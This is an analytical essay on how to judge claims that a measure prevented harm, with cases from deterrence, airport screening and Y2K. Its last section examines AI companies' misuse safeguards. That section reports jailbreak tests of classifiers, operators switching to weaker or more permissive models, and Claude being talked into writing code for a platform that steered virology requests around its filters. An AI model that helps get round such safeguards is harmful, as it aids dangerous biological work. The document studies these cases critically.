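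Scholars of deterrence have the same problem with short-lived successes. In May 1938 Hitler told his generals that he had decided to destroy Czechoslovakia and ordered them to be ready by October 1. At the end of September he agreed to a conference in Munich instead. Because the Allies captured the German archives, the evidence that he planned an attack and then dropped it is unusually good. But Fearon concludes that Britain and France averted the attack through both threats and concessions. Hitler received the Czech borderlands, and his troops occupied Prague six months later. *Deterrence* and *Testing Deterrence Theory* both ultimately classify the case as a failure, while the data set in *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* has a separate category for compromises.

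To show that Trump stopped a larger war between India and Pakistan, we would need comparable records from May 2025. These would have to include an order for the next round of attacks, dated before the American calls, and a note from the same day saying that the leaders had cancelled it because of what American officials told them. A memoir written years later would be much weaker evidence, since by then everyone would know how valuable the credit was. India and Pakistan may keep such papers secret for decades. The United States could release its notes of the calls sooner, along with the intelligence that prompted them, which might show whether anybody had seen a nuclear weapon being moved.

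## What evidence can show prevention when nothing happened?

The best evidence comes from introducing a measure in some places, withholding it from others and comparing the harm in each. Security agencies seldom do this, so most claims of prevention rest on weaker methods. Some of these can still show that a measure reduces harm, while others show only whether it could stop an attempt, or how much harm it would have to prevent to justify its cost.

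### Withholding the measure

In October 1972 the police in Kansas City, Missouri, stopped routine patrols in five beats for a year and sent officers there only when somebody called. They doubled or tripled patrols in another five beats and left five more unchanged. Researchers from the Police Foundation found no significant differences among the three groups in crime or in residents' fear of it. All 15 beats were in the same city and were compared over the same year, so a change in the economy or the weather could hardly explain the result.

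Five beats is a small group, though, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Officers also kept driving into the unpatrolled beats to answer calls, so burglars may not have noticed much difference.

When the harm is rare, a trial is much more likely to record too few cases to show whether a measure works. Suppose terrorists attack one unguarded railway station in 2,000 each year, and guards halve that rate. In a ten-year trial with 1,000 guarded stations and 1,000 unguarded ones, there would be an average of 2.5 attacks at the guarded stations and 5 at the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The trial could also mislead if the guards merely drove attackers to the unguarded stations, because the guarded ones would look much safer even though the total number of attacks had not changed.

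A lapsed law or an exhausted budget can provide a similar, unplanned test, but only if the measure actually stops. Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law expired in June 2026.

For counterterrorism, even much weaker comparisons are rare. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched for them on behalf of the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They used a five-point scale on which a randomised experiment scores 5 and a simple correlation scores 1 or 2. Their minimum was roughly a 3, which a study could reach by comparing places with and without the measure, or by carefully analysing events over time. They located more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, of which 354 seemed to discuss an evaluation and ten met the standard. Three of the ten were medical, including a simulation of smallpox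 vaccination, which left seven. (They searched only in English and had no access to classified work.)

Lum and colleagues planned to start updating the review in January 2007, but its last revision, in October 2009, made only a minor change of wording. Campbell researchers have since worked on narrower topics. *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism* (Sydes, Hine and colleagues, 2023) found 70 eligible studies of work by police, courts and prisons, 16 of them randomised trials. Only 14 of the 70 counted terrorist incidents, and only one looked at whether attacks had moved elsewhere. *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets* (Marchment, Clemmow and Gill, 2025) reported that nobody had yet systematically reviewed the physical protection of places such as stations and stadiums against terrorism.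 *Campbell title registrations to date* (2024) lists a new review of measures meant to deter terrorists, but the review's results do not seem to have been published yet.

### Before and after: metal detectors at airports

Five of the seven studies that Lum and colleagues accepted dealt with airport security. From January 5, 1973, American airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, Landes counted 124 hijackings of American airliners from 1968 to 1972, including failed attempts, and 11 from the start of 1973 to the autumn of 1976.

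The searches got the credit almost at once. TIME's *Eureka Something Works* noted in 1973 that nobody had hijacked a domestic airliner for five months, compared with twelve hijackings in the same months of the previous year, and declared it "hard to argue with success". If hijackings had continued at the previous year's rate, the chance of five months without one would have been about six in a million, so something had almost certainly changed, but the searches were not the only change.

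On February 15, 1973, the United States and Cuba signed a treaty that required each to extradite or punish hijackers. Hijacking for ransom was also becoming less attractive. In late 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper had parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 and vanished. Seventeen others tried to copy him, and all of them failed. The airlines then modified the rear doors of the aircraft that the parachutists had used, and Landes thinks the chances of success were poor enough by the end of 1972 to discourage further attempts. Some observers thought hijacking was a fad that had run its course.

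Hijackings outside the United States provide a rough check on the fad explanation. They also fell, from 174 in 1968–72 to 56 afterwards. If American hijackings had fallen in the same proportion, there would have been about 40 from 1973 on. The fad would therefore leave 29 of the missing hijackings unexplained. That figure probably underestimates the effect of American measures, because foreign airports were also installing metal detectors.

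Landes made a more careful estimate by fitting a statistical model to hijackings before 1973, taking into account how often the authorities caught the hijacker. He used it to forecast how many more hijackings there would have been without the searches if the chance of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level of 81%. The forecasts ranged from 41 to 60, though he gives the upper figure as 67 in his conclusion. The lower forecasts came from versions of the model that allowed for foreign hijackings.

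These forecasts still don't separate the effect of the searches from that of the treaty, which also made arrest more likely. Landes attributed about 55% of the reduction to the risk of getting caught before boarding, which only the searches could explain. The treaty can't explain all of the rest, because the share of hijackers heading for Cuba had already fallen from 96% in 1969 to 25% in 1972.

A more serious objection is that terrorists may have switched to other attacks. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which terrorists held hostages in a building. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* describes the substitution as one for one. The switch may have made matters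 worse, since kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings did, according to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023).

Lum and colleagues combined the studies and found an average of 6.3 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period, usually three months. The average across all the findings was a fall of about one attack, which was not statistically significant. That figure is a poor estimate of the net effect because it averages the results for different kinds of attack instead of adding them up. Lum and colleagues also acknowledge that several of the studies came from the same researchers and used overlapping data.

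I doubt that one-for-one substitution is right for hijackers as a whole.

 

The fall in hijackings and the rise in kidnappings may have involved mostly different people, and the kidnappings may have had other causes. Many of the American hijackers were fugitives, extortionists or people who wanted to live in Cuba. Of the roughly 72 adults arrested, courts sent 17 to mental institutions. A fugitive who can't board an aircraft with a gun is unlikely to kidnap an ambassador instead. *Testing a rational choice model* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) found that security measures reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not by terrorists.

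The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions rates airport security as "Promising" for reducing hijackings, which seems fair if the rating isn't applied to terrorism in general. The benefit also weakened for a time. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, as hijackers smuggled plastic guns aboard or threatened to ignite bottles of supposedly flammable liquid. Landes's data ended in 1976, so they don't cover this rise.

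### Comparing places: the year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent $200 billion to $500 billion on the problem, according to *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, and there were few serious failures. Some countries prepared far less than others for the same date, so comparing them seems a natural way to find out whether the repairs were necessary.

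Quiggin (2004) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent on Y2K preparations was wasted. Italy's official Y2K committee did not meet until February 1999, and Eastern Europe did almost nothing. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. January 1 passed quietly in the unprepared countries too, which puzzled many of the people who had managed repairs elsewhere. Maggie Parent, Morgan Stanley's representative in an international Y2K group, had expected "some significant blowouts", according to *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*.

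One reply is that the unprepared countries depended less on computers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* argues this about Russia and Eastern Europe. Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, said the same of Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam. Quiggin accepts the argument for very poor countries but not for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that countries with older systems should have had more trouble, since the fault was most common in old software.

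A better reply is that Italy benefited from other countries' repairs. If an American company corrects a database program and sells the new version in Milan, its Italian customers get the repair without Italy paying for a national campaign. Italy was like an unvaccinated child in a vaccinated school, whose good health doesn't show that the vaccine was unnecessary. Quiggin answers that Australia could have waited and done the same. That is a fair criticism of Australia's spending, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to do the repairs. Waiting also wouldn't have fixed programs that companies had written for themselves, since no foreign supplier would correct them.

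Italy had also repaired some of its critical systems, so its experience is better evidence that a country could manage with limited repairs than that it could manage with none. Limited repairs are close to what Quiggin recommends. He thinks most organisations should have waited for faults to appear and then fixed them, except in a few critical systems.

Engineers had more direct evidence that the faults were real, because they had found them. In Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?*, Frank Petersmark of the insurer Amerisure said there was no question that the code his staff examined would have failed without repairs. The US president's council on Y2K cited surveys in which more than 70% of companies had experienced date faults before January 2000. The public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin reasonably takes this as evidence that companies could fix most faults after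 they appeared.

Finding a fault in testing is unusually good evidence of what a program would have done if the fault had not been fixed. But it doesn't show how much damage the fault would have caused. If checking a system costs $100,000 and there is a 20% chance that it would otherwise fail, checking it pays only if a failure would cost more than $500,000. A failure would probably cost less than that at a payroll office that can write cheques by hand for a week, but it might cost far more at a power station.

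Some faults did get through. A video shop in New York charged a customer a late fee of $91,000, an error that was presumably corrected within minutes. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions an American spy satellite that was out of action for a few days. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover that fault until May 2000, which shows that waiting for failures works only if somebody notices them in time.

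Quiggin also uses 1999 as a test. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur that year, since many financial systems look ahead and some organisations had begun their 2000 accounting year. Nobody reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. This is good evidence against a general collapse, but an estimate of zero is too confident. By the rule of three, a year without failures is compatible with an expected number as high as three, and Gartner's proportions would then imply five or six more from 2000 on. Many large organisations had also finished their most urgent repairs before 1999.

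The sceptics are probably right that much of the checking was unnecessary, but some of the repairs did prevent real failures, as the engineers say. Nobody knows how much of the work was needed. The research company IDC put the cost of the hype at $70 billion, which is between 14% and 35% of the total, so even on that estimate most of the money was not wasted. Quiggin complains that no government seriously compared the costs and benefits afterwards. Australia's official account of a programme that had cost the country an estimated A$12 billion was 17 pages long. A useful study would have taken similar companies in one country with the same old software and compared those that had checked it with those that had not, counting their failures and the cost of fixing them.

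### Staged attacks

Staged tests can show how well a security measure works without waiting for a real attack. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried fake explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Three detections in 70 attempts imply a plausible detection rate of about 1% to 12%. Attacks on airliners are too rare for counting them to give such a precise estimate within a lifetime.

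But the tests did not show that screening was useless. The investigators knew how checkpoints worked, while an amateur bomber may be nervous and hide his device badly. A bomber might also stay away because he wrongly believes he has an even chance of getting caught. Screening would then deter him even though it would probably have missed him, at least until he read about the test results.

The results rule out the explanation that there were few bombings because screeners were catching a steady stream of skilled bombers. If screeners had missed 95% of those bombers, there would have been many more explosions. Either few skilled bombers tried, or something else stopped or discouraged them.

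An agency that relies on staged tests can also train its staff to pass them. Screeners who have seen the same fake bomb ten times will recognise it but may miss a new design. The score is a measurable proxy for the harm one cares about, and it becomes less informative once people work to improve the score itself.

### Outsiders who read the files

An audit of secret files can show whether a measure mattered in particular cases, as the 2014 audit of the NSA's phone records did. A 2016 British review used a similar method to examine different programmes and reached a more favourable conclusion. David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, led a team with security clearance that examined about 60 cases supplied by the intelligence agencies and considered whether the agencies could have got the same results in other ways. He concluded that the agencies had proved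 their case for three kinds of bulk power, including intercepting communications in bulk. He found a distinct but unproven case for a fourth, hacking large numbers of devices.

This method can therefore support a measure as well as discredit it. But even when an agency's chosen successes hold up, outsiders don't know how often the measure failed or wasted investigators' time. An auditor could avoid this problem by sampling investigations at random, including ones that ended in an attack or led nowhere.

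People who were deterred before they came to anyone's attention leave no record. But those who attempted something else may explain what put them off their first choice. Marchment and colleagues describe Mark Domingo, who plotted to bomb a rally in California in 2019. He told an undercover FBI agent that he had considered a Jewish place of worship but was put off by the businesses and security cameras in the area. The cameras seem to have helped protect that building, although they didn't stop him from planning an attack.

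Eric Rudolph, who bombed the Olympic park in Atlanta in 1996, wrote that the guards had stopped searching bags once the crowds became too large, and that he then knew he could bring in a bomb. His account suggests that consistent searches might have kept him out. But he wrote it years later and may have wanted to seem more calculating than he was.

### Near misses

On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators later reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 85 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. If each had carried a 1% chance of collision, there would have been a 43% chance that all 85 would end safely. Three years without a collision were therefore weak evidence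 that the procedures worked. The near misses were good evidence that the procedures often failed to keep aircraft safely apart.

Near misses are useful evidence because they are far more common than disasters. If an airport moves its helicopter route and close approaches fall from 26 a year to two, that suggests an improvement long before anyone could detect a change in the number of collisions. But a count of near misses is only a proxy. It may rise because pilots have become more willing to report them, or fall because managers punish those who do. The worst accidents may also have a different cause that produces few near misses.

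People often find near misses reassuring. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned spacecraft mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, including skipping a review to save time. In one version the mission succeeded, in another the spacecraft was lost, and in a third it ran into trouble but survived because it happened to be facing the right way. Participants, who included NASA staff, rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and higher than after the loss.

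In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Those who learned that the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive on, even though Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same probability of damage. Because they knew the probability, the earlier escapes should have made no difference. In real life the probability is usually unknown, so surviving several storms is some evidence that the rover is sturdy. The mistake is to count an escape as a full success without asking what prevented the damage.

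How people describe a near miss affects what they learn from it. Tinsley and Dillon, in later experiments with Matthew Cronin, found that people took more risks after a near miss that looked like a disaster that did not happen, and fewer after one that looked like a disaster that almost happened. An agency that wants to defend its measures therefore has a reason to describe a near miss as a disaster that did not happen.

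### How much would it have to prevent?

A break-even calculation shows how much harm a measure would have to prevent to be worth its cost. People can then ask whether that amount is believable, but the calculation provides no evidence that the measure works.

Landes estimated that airport searches had added $194 million to security costs by late 1976, or about 26 cents per passenger. That comes to between $3.2 million and $4.7 million per hijacking prevented if we credit the searches with all the prevention, and up to $9.3 million if we credit a generous share to the treaty with Cuba. The searches had lowered the chance that any given flight would be hijacked by between 1.2 and 3.4 in a million. Dividing 26 cents by those figures shows that the searches paid for themselves if being hijacked was as bad for the average passenger as losing between $77,000 and $219,000 in 1974 dollars.

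That is a high price, since most hijacked passengers at the time lost some hours and were badly frightened. Landes also left out the passengers' time. If each search took five minutes and passengers valued their time at $3 an hour, including it would nearly double the cost. But his estimate covered hijackings like those of the early 1970s. The cost would be much easier to justify if the searches had also prevented one attack like those of September 11.

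John Mueller and Mark Stewart applied the same reasoning to American domestic security after 2001. The formula is

N = C / (L × R)

where C is the yearly cost of the measure, L is the loss from one successful attack and R is the share of the risk that the measure removes. N is how many attacks a year there would have to be without the measure for it to break even. Mueller and Stewart estimated that federal, state and local governments were spending $75 billion a year more than before the September 11 attacks, and assumed that this removed 45% of the risk. They left out the costs to companies and travellers, which would raise the break-even point. They put the loss from a car bomb like the one that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010 at about $100 million. Dividing $75 billion by $45 million gives 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day. The spending would have to avert 750 of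 them.

There is no sign that terrorists were about to attack on that scale, so the spending can't be worthwhile if car bombs are the main danger. The result depends heavily on the size of the attack, however:

| Loss from one attack | Attacks needed without the added security |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | 33 a year |
| $200 billion, roughly the scale of September 11 | One every 14 months |
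| $5 trillion, such as a nuclear explosion in a large city | One every 30 years |

Someone who thinks terrorists would otherwise destroy a city every 30 years can accept Mueller and Stewart's method and still support the whole budget. I think that rate is far too high, but neither the calculation nor the absence of such attacks since 2001 can rule it out. The calculation does require defenders of the budget to state the attack rate they assume, which they can't do by listing foiled car bombs.

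A single figure for the whole budget also hides large differences between measures. In an earlier study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller estimated that strengthened cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved and armed air marshals about $180 million. The doors would still cost less per life saved even if each estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

The same caution applies when the record of attacks looks reassuring. Security Management, a trade magazine, summarised a study by Mueller and Stewart that cited 20 attacks on airports in the United States and Europe between 1998 and 2011, with 64 deaths, or fewer than five a year. If society values a life at $10 million, stopping all of these attacks would have been worth about $46 million a year in lives saved, spread over hundreds of airports. This is a good argument against buying much more airport security, but a weaker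 one for removing existing security, because the attacks happened despite it and nobody knows how many more there would have been without it.

### Questions for any claim of prevention

| Question | What a good answer would contain |
|---|---|
| Which harm did the measure prevent? | A description that somebody wrote down before the result was known |
| How often would it have happened otherwise? | A baseline rate from a source other than the measure's defenders |
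| What did the measure do in the case? | Dated records that distinguish contribution from necessity |
| Who chose the examples? | Cases picked at random or by outsiders, with failures included |
| What happened where the measure was absent? | Similar places, or a period when it really stopped |
| Did the harm move elsewhere? | Counts of other targets and methods, over several years |
| Which result would have counted against the measure? | A prediction that could have turned out wrong |
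| How much would it have to prevent to be worth its cost? | A break-even sum with every assumption stated |

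## Have AI companies' safeguards stopped serious misuse?

AI companies' safeguards have interrupted some misuse and pushed some of it onto weaker models, but nobody has shown that they prevented a catastrophe. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, such as a thief who has a chatbot write malware. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Like the security agencies, these companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can seldom check them. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified".

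The companies' claims rest on four kinds of count:

| Safeguard | What a company can count | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Banning accounts | Accounts and operations removed | What the operators had already done, and what they used next |
| Blocking requests | Refusals, or failed attempts to beat the filter in tests | Whether an answer would have led to an attack |
| Removing capabilities | Points lost on a test of dangerous skills | Whether attackers needed those skills |
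| Holding models back | People who have no access | What those people would have done with it |

All four counts show that a company used a safeguard. Showing that the safeguard helped prevent misuse requires records of what particular people did when it hindered them, and a few such records exist. It is harder to show that the safeguard was necessary, because most operators can use other models.

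### Banned accounts

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4.

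Both the Russian and Iranian influence operations had achieved a good deal before OpenAI banned their accounts. The Russians released a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The earliest article appeared in July 2025, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

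Neither campaign seems to have depended on ChatGPT. The Russians ran a front research centre in Latin America. Its local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for and wrote most of its material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT for some forged documents and audio scripts, but mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

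Losing ChatGPT would slow such operators somewhat, but they could recover much of the lost time by switching to another model. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had described operators who already used several models, including a probably Russian group that had returned after an earlier disruption. Checking whether the seven invented journalists stopped publishing would be one way to test the October bans, but outsiders would find that difficult because OpenAI didn't name the outlets.

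Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. Several had already done serious harm:

| Operation | What it had done before Anthropic acted | How it could continue |
|---|---|---|
| A lone French-speaking hacker | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, including political parties and media | He used stolen access keys, so he could steal more |
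| A French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Published at least 8,913 articles, which hardly anybody read | Another model, or human writers |
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed | They had built simulation software that didn't need Claude |
| A platform selling hidden access to virologists | Served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service | It was back within days and sent sensitive requests to other models |

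Anthropic says it caught the fake news network before it could build a real audience. But the agency had registered the sites in mid-2025, and nearly 9,000 articles had attracted little response. Most influence campaigns fail to find an audience even if no one bans them, so the ban may have prevented little.

The case for banning the hacker is stronger, since he was clearly capable of doing harm. How much harm a ban prevents depends on how long it stops him. Over about a month, he broke into a new organisation roughly every two days. At that rate, delaying such a hacker by five days prevents two or three break-ins, and if he gives up, the ban may prevent dozens. The virology platform returned within days, which suggests that organised operators recover quickly.

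Anthropic calls all of these cases disruptions. It writes that in the weapons cases it banned every account it could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". That claim is too strong for the Yemeni rocket programme, because its engineers could go on simulating flights offline. People who publicly discussed the NSA's 54 cases also treated a contribution as if it had been necessary.

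The number of banned accounts is an even poorer measure of prevention, because one operation can use thousands of accounts. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of all its bans. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training its own models on Claude's answers, and of quickly moving its traffic to a second pool when those accounts were banned. The bans would add thousands to an annual total even though the copying continued.

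### Blocked requests

Sometimes a refusal visibly changes what a user does. A Russian-speaking operator who supplied propaganda to a radio station in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. This is good evidence that the refusal contributed to the change, although he could have added the names himself.

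The filters with the highest stakes are those against biological weapons. Anthropic switched on its new safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They include classifiers, separate AI systems that read a conversation and block answers that could help somebody make such a weapon. Anthropic took this precaution because it could no longer rule out that its model would help a novice. It has since written that Opus 4 was well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user.

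Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the classifiers with 10,000 prompts designed to trick the model. The classifiers cut the prompts' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to try to trick the model, and four of the 339 participants got past all eight test questions within five days.

OpenAI tested a similar monitor on its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025. The monitor blocked 98.7% of the dangerous conversations that human testers had produced, but the test didn't account for people who rephrase a request after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, somebody who tried 100 times would have a 73% chance of getting at least one answer. One answer is far from enough to build a weapon, though, and the company should notice a hundred blocked attempts.

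Like the undercover tests at American airports, these results show how hard a safeguard is to get past. Estimating how much harm it prevents also requires knowing what people could do without the safeguard, and a large trial has tested this for novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly chose which participants could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers.

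Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Still, if unfiltered models gave novices so little help, the filters of mid-2025 can't have kept many novices from making a virus.

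That may no longer be true of 2026 models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for one task, joining pieces of DNA. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. The models had often given them bad advice, but the researchers found that newer models no longer make several of these mistakes.

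Of the 29 people who had the right pieces and the right method, 12 (41%) succeeded. That figure probably overstates how well the others would have done with good advice, because people who noticed that a model was wrong about the DNA were probably also more careful at the bench.

Computer-based tasks show much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty in getting information with both peaceful and dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. Companies aim their filters at a narrower set of answers about weapons, so this doesn't mean that the filters had failed. Experts also did better with AI when Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model in 2026. Biologists with doctorates who used the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on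 plans for a biological catastrophe, compared with 0.37 without it, though none of the plans was fully workable.

### Why a year and a half without an attack proves little

Nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with AI's help since Anthropic switched on its filters in May 2025. This could be because the filters work, but it could also be because very few people want biological weapons, or because the models can't yet help them enough.

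Suppose that unfiltered models would lead to one such attack every 20 years, and that filters prevent all of them. An 18-month period without an attack is then only about 1.08 times as likely if the filters work as it is if they do nothing. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the filters work should raise that to 52%. Even this small increase overstates the evidence for the filters, because an attacker could have used an older model or one from a company with weaker safeguards.

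Anthropic's files contain better evidence, because they record classifiers changing someone's behaviour at the point where they operate. In May 2026, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher spent weeks using two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models provided mostly clerical help, and much less than a stronger model would have.

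It is much less clear whether the filter prevented any harm. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher meant to hurt anyone. The help that the filter withheld might have led to a pandemic virus, but similar work can also help scientists recognise dangerous natural strains early. In three other cases, scientists used Claude for worrying research on poxviruses, venoms and toxins with little obstruction, because the filters don't cover work so close to ordinary medicine.

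The virology platform is a more discouraging example. Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for experiments that could make the chikungunya virus more harmful, which led investigators to the platform. Its developer responded by sending biology questions to more permissive models, and he built a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because he had presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

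Filters against hacking have a somewhat better record. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. But it also targeted another American company's best model. During the period its report covers, Anthropic found malicious hacking on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on Fable, which has stronger safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards work, though Fable is newer and had less time to attract criminals, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices.

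### Removed capabilities

A company can also try to make a model worse at something dangerous, which matters most if anyone can download the model and switch off its filters. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

The score is a proxy for harm, and how much the 9.5-point drop reduces harm depends on how attackers work. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the model's chance of completing each one equals its score on the test. With one try at each step, the removal would cut the chance of completing the attack from 37% to 12%. With three tries, that chance would fall only from 99% to 93%. Hackers can often try again, although each failure gives the victim another chance to notice them.

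Moonshot's previous model scored 33%, so K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Even after the removal, it is much more useful to a criminal than the older model was. The removal may still have made some attacks fail that would have succeeded with a version trained on everything.

The score may have stayed high partly because hacking relies heavily on general programming and reasoning skills. Anthropic, which accuses Moonshot too of copying Claude, found in experiments that a model trained on another model's conversations can gain dangerous abilities even when those conversations contain little about them. Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on November 4, 2026. Anyone with enough computing power can now train the missing material back in, and Moonshot can't ban them from using the model.

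### Models held back

OpenAI provided an early test of withholding a model when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version. The full model could write passable paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

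Those nine quiet months prove little by themselves, but OpenAI then ended the measure by releasing the full model, and security measures are seldom lifted. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published a copy of the model in August. No surge in fake news followed either release, so holding GPT-2 back probably prevented little misuse, at least of the kind OpenAI had feared. Defenders of the delay could reply that it did little harm and gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text, which was useful even if few spammers were waiting for the model.

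GPT-2, which sceptics sometimes cite as a reason to doubt later warnings, is a fair reason to distrust a company's first guess about a new model. But it is a weak comparison for current models because it could not break into a computer. Anthropic restricted its Mythos models because they are exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had a similar tool.

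This approach can provide better evidence than a year without serious misuse. When Mythos finds a flaw and an engineer repairs it, the result is a dated record of a real weakness, like the records of faults that programmers found before the year 2000. But the record doesn't show that a criminal would have found the same flaw.

A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. According to Anthropic, every attempt to reach the model failed. These failed attempts show that the threat was real and that the restriction held. The group kept breaking into companies with stolen access to other models, so the restriction limited its tools but did not stop its crimes.

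Anthropic also reported no misuse of Mythos, but few people can use it. If one model has 1% as many users as another, and its users are just as likely to be criminals, we would expect about 1% as many cases of misuse even if nobody had vetted the users.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. He also announced a delay to training. The release pause is too recent to judge by its results. Everyone can still use Anthropic's existing models, so a winter without serious misuse would not show that the pause had prevented any.

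### The comparison with open-weight models

Supporters of safeguards can point to blocked attempts, operators' efforts to get around the filters, and the preparedness paradox. Sceptics can reply that GPT-2 was harmless and that unfiltered models barely helped novices in the laboratory. Many operators also continued after a ban. Both sides have good evidence about particular cases, but the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence for either.

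Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closer to a comparison group. Users can remove the safeguards, and no company can monitor or ban someone who runs a model on a private computer. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months, so open-weight models about as capable as the leading closed models of mid-2025 have been available for roughly a year, and no known biological attack has involved one.

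A year without an attack is more informative when the available models are largely unfiltered than when they have filters. It is evidence against the view that unfiltered models of that ability would cause frequent attacks. By the rule of three, however, it rules out only average rates above about three attacks a year. If open access caused one attack every ten years, that would be terrible, yet about nine years in ten would still pass without one.

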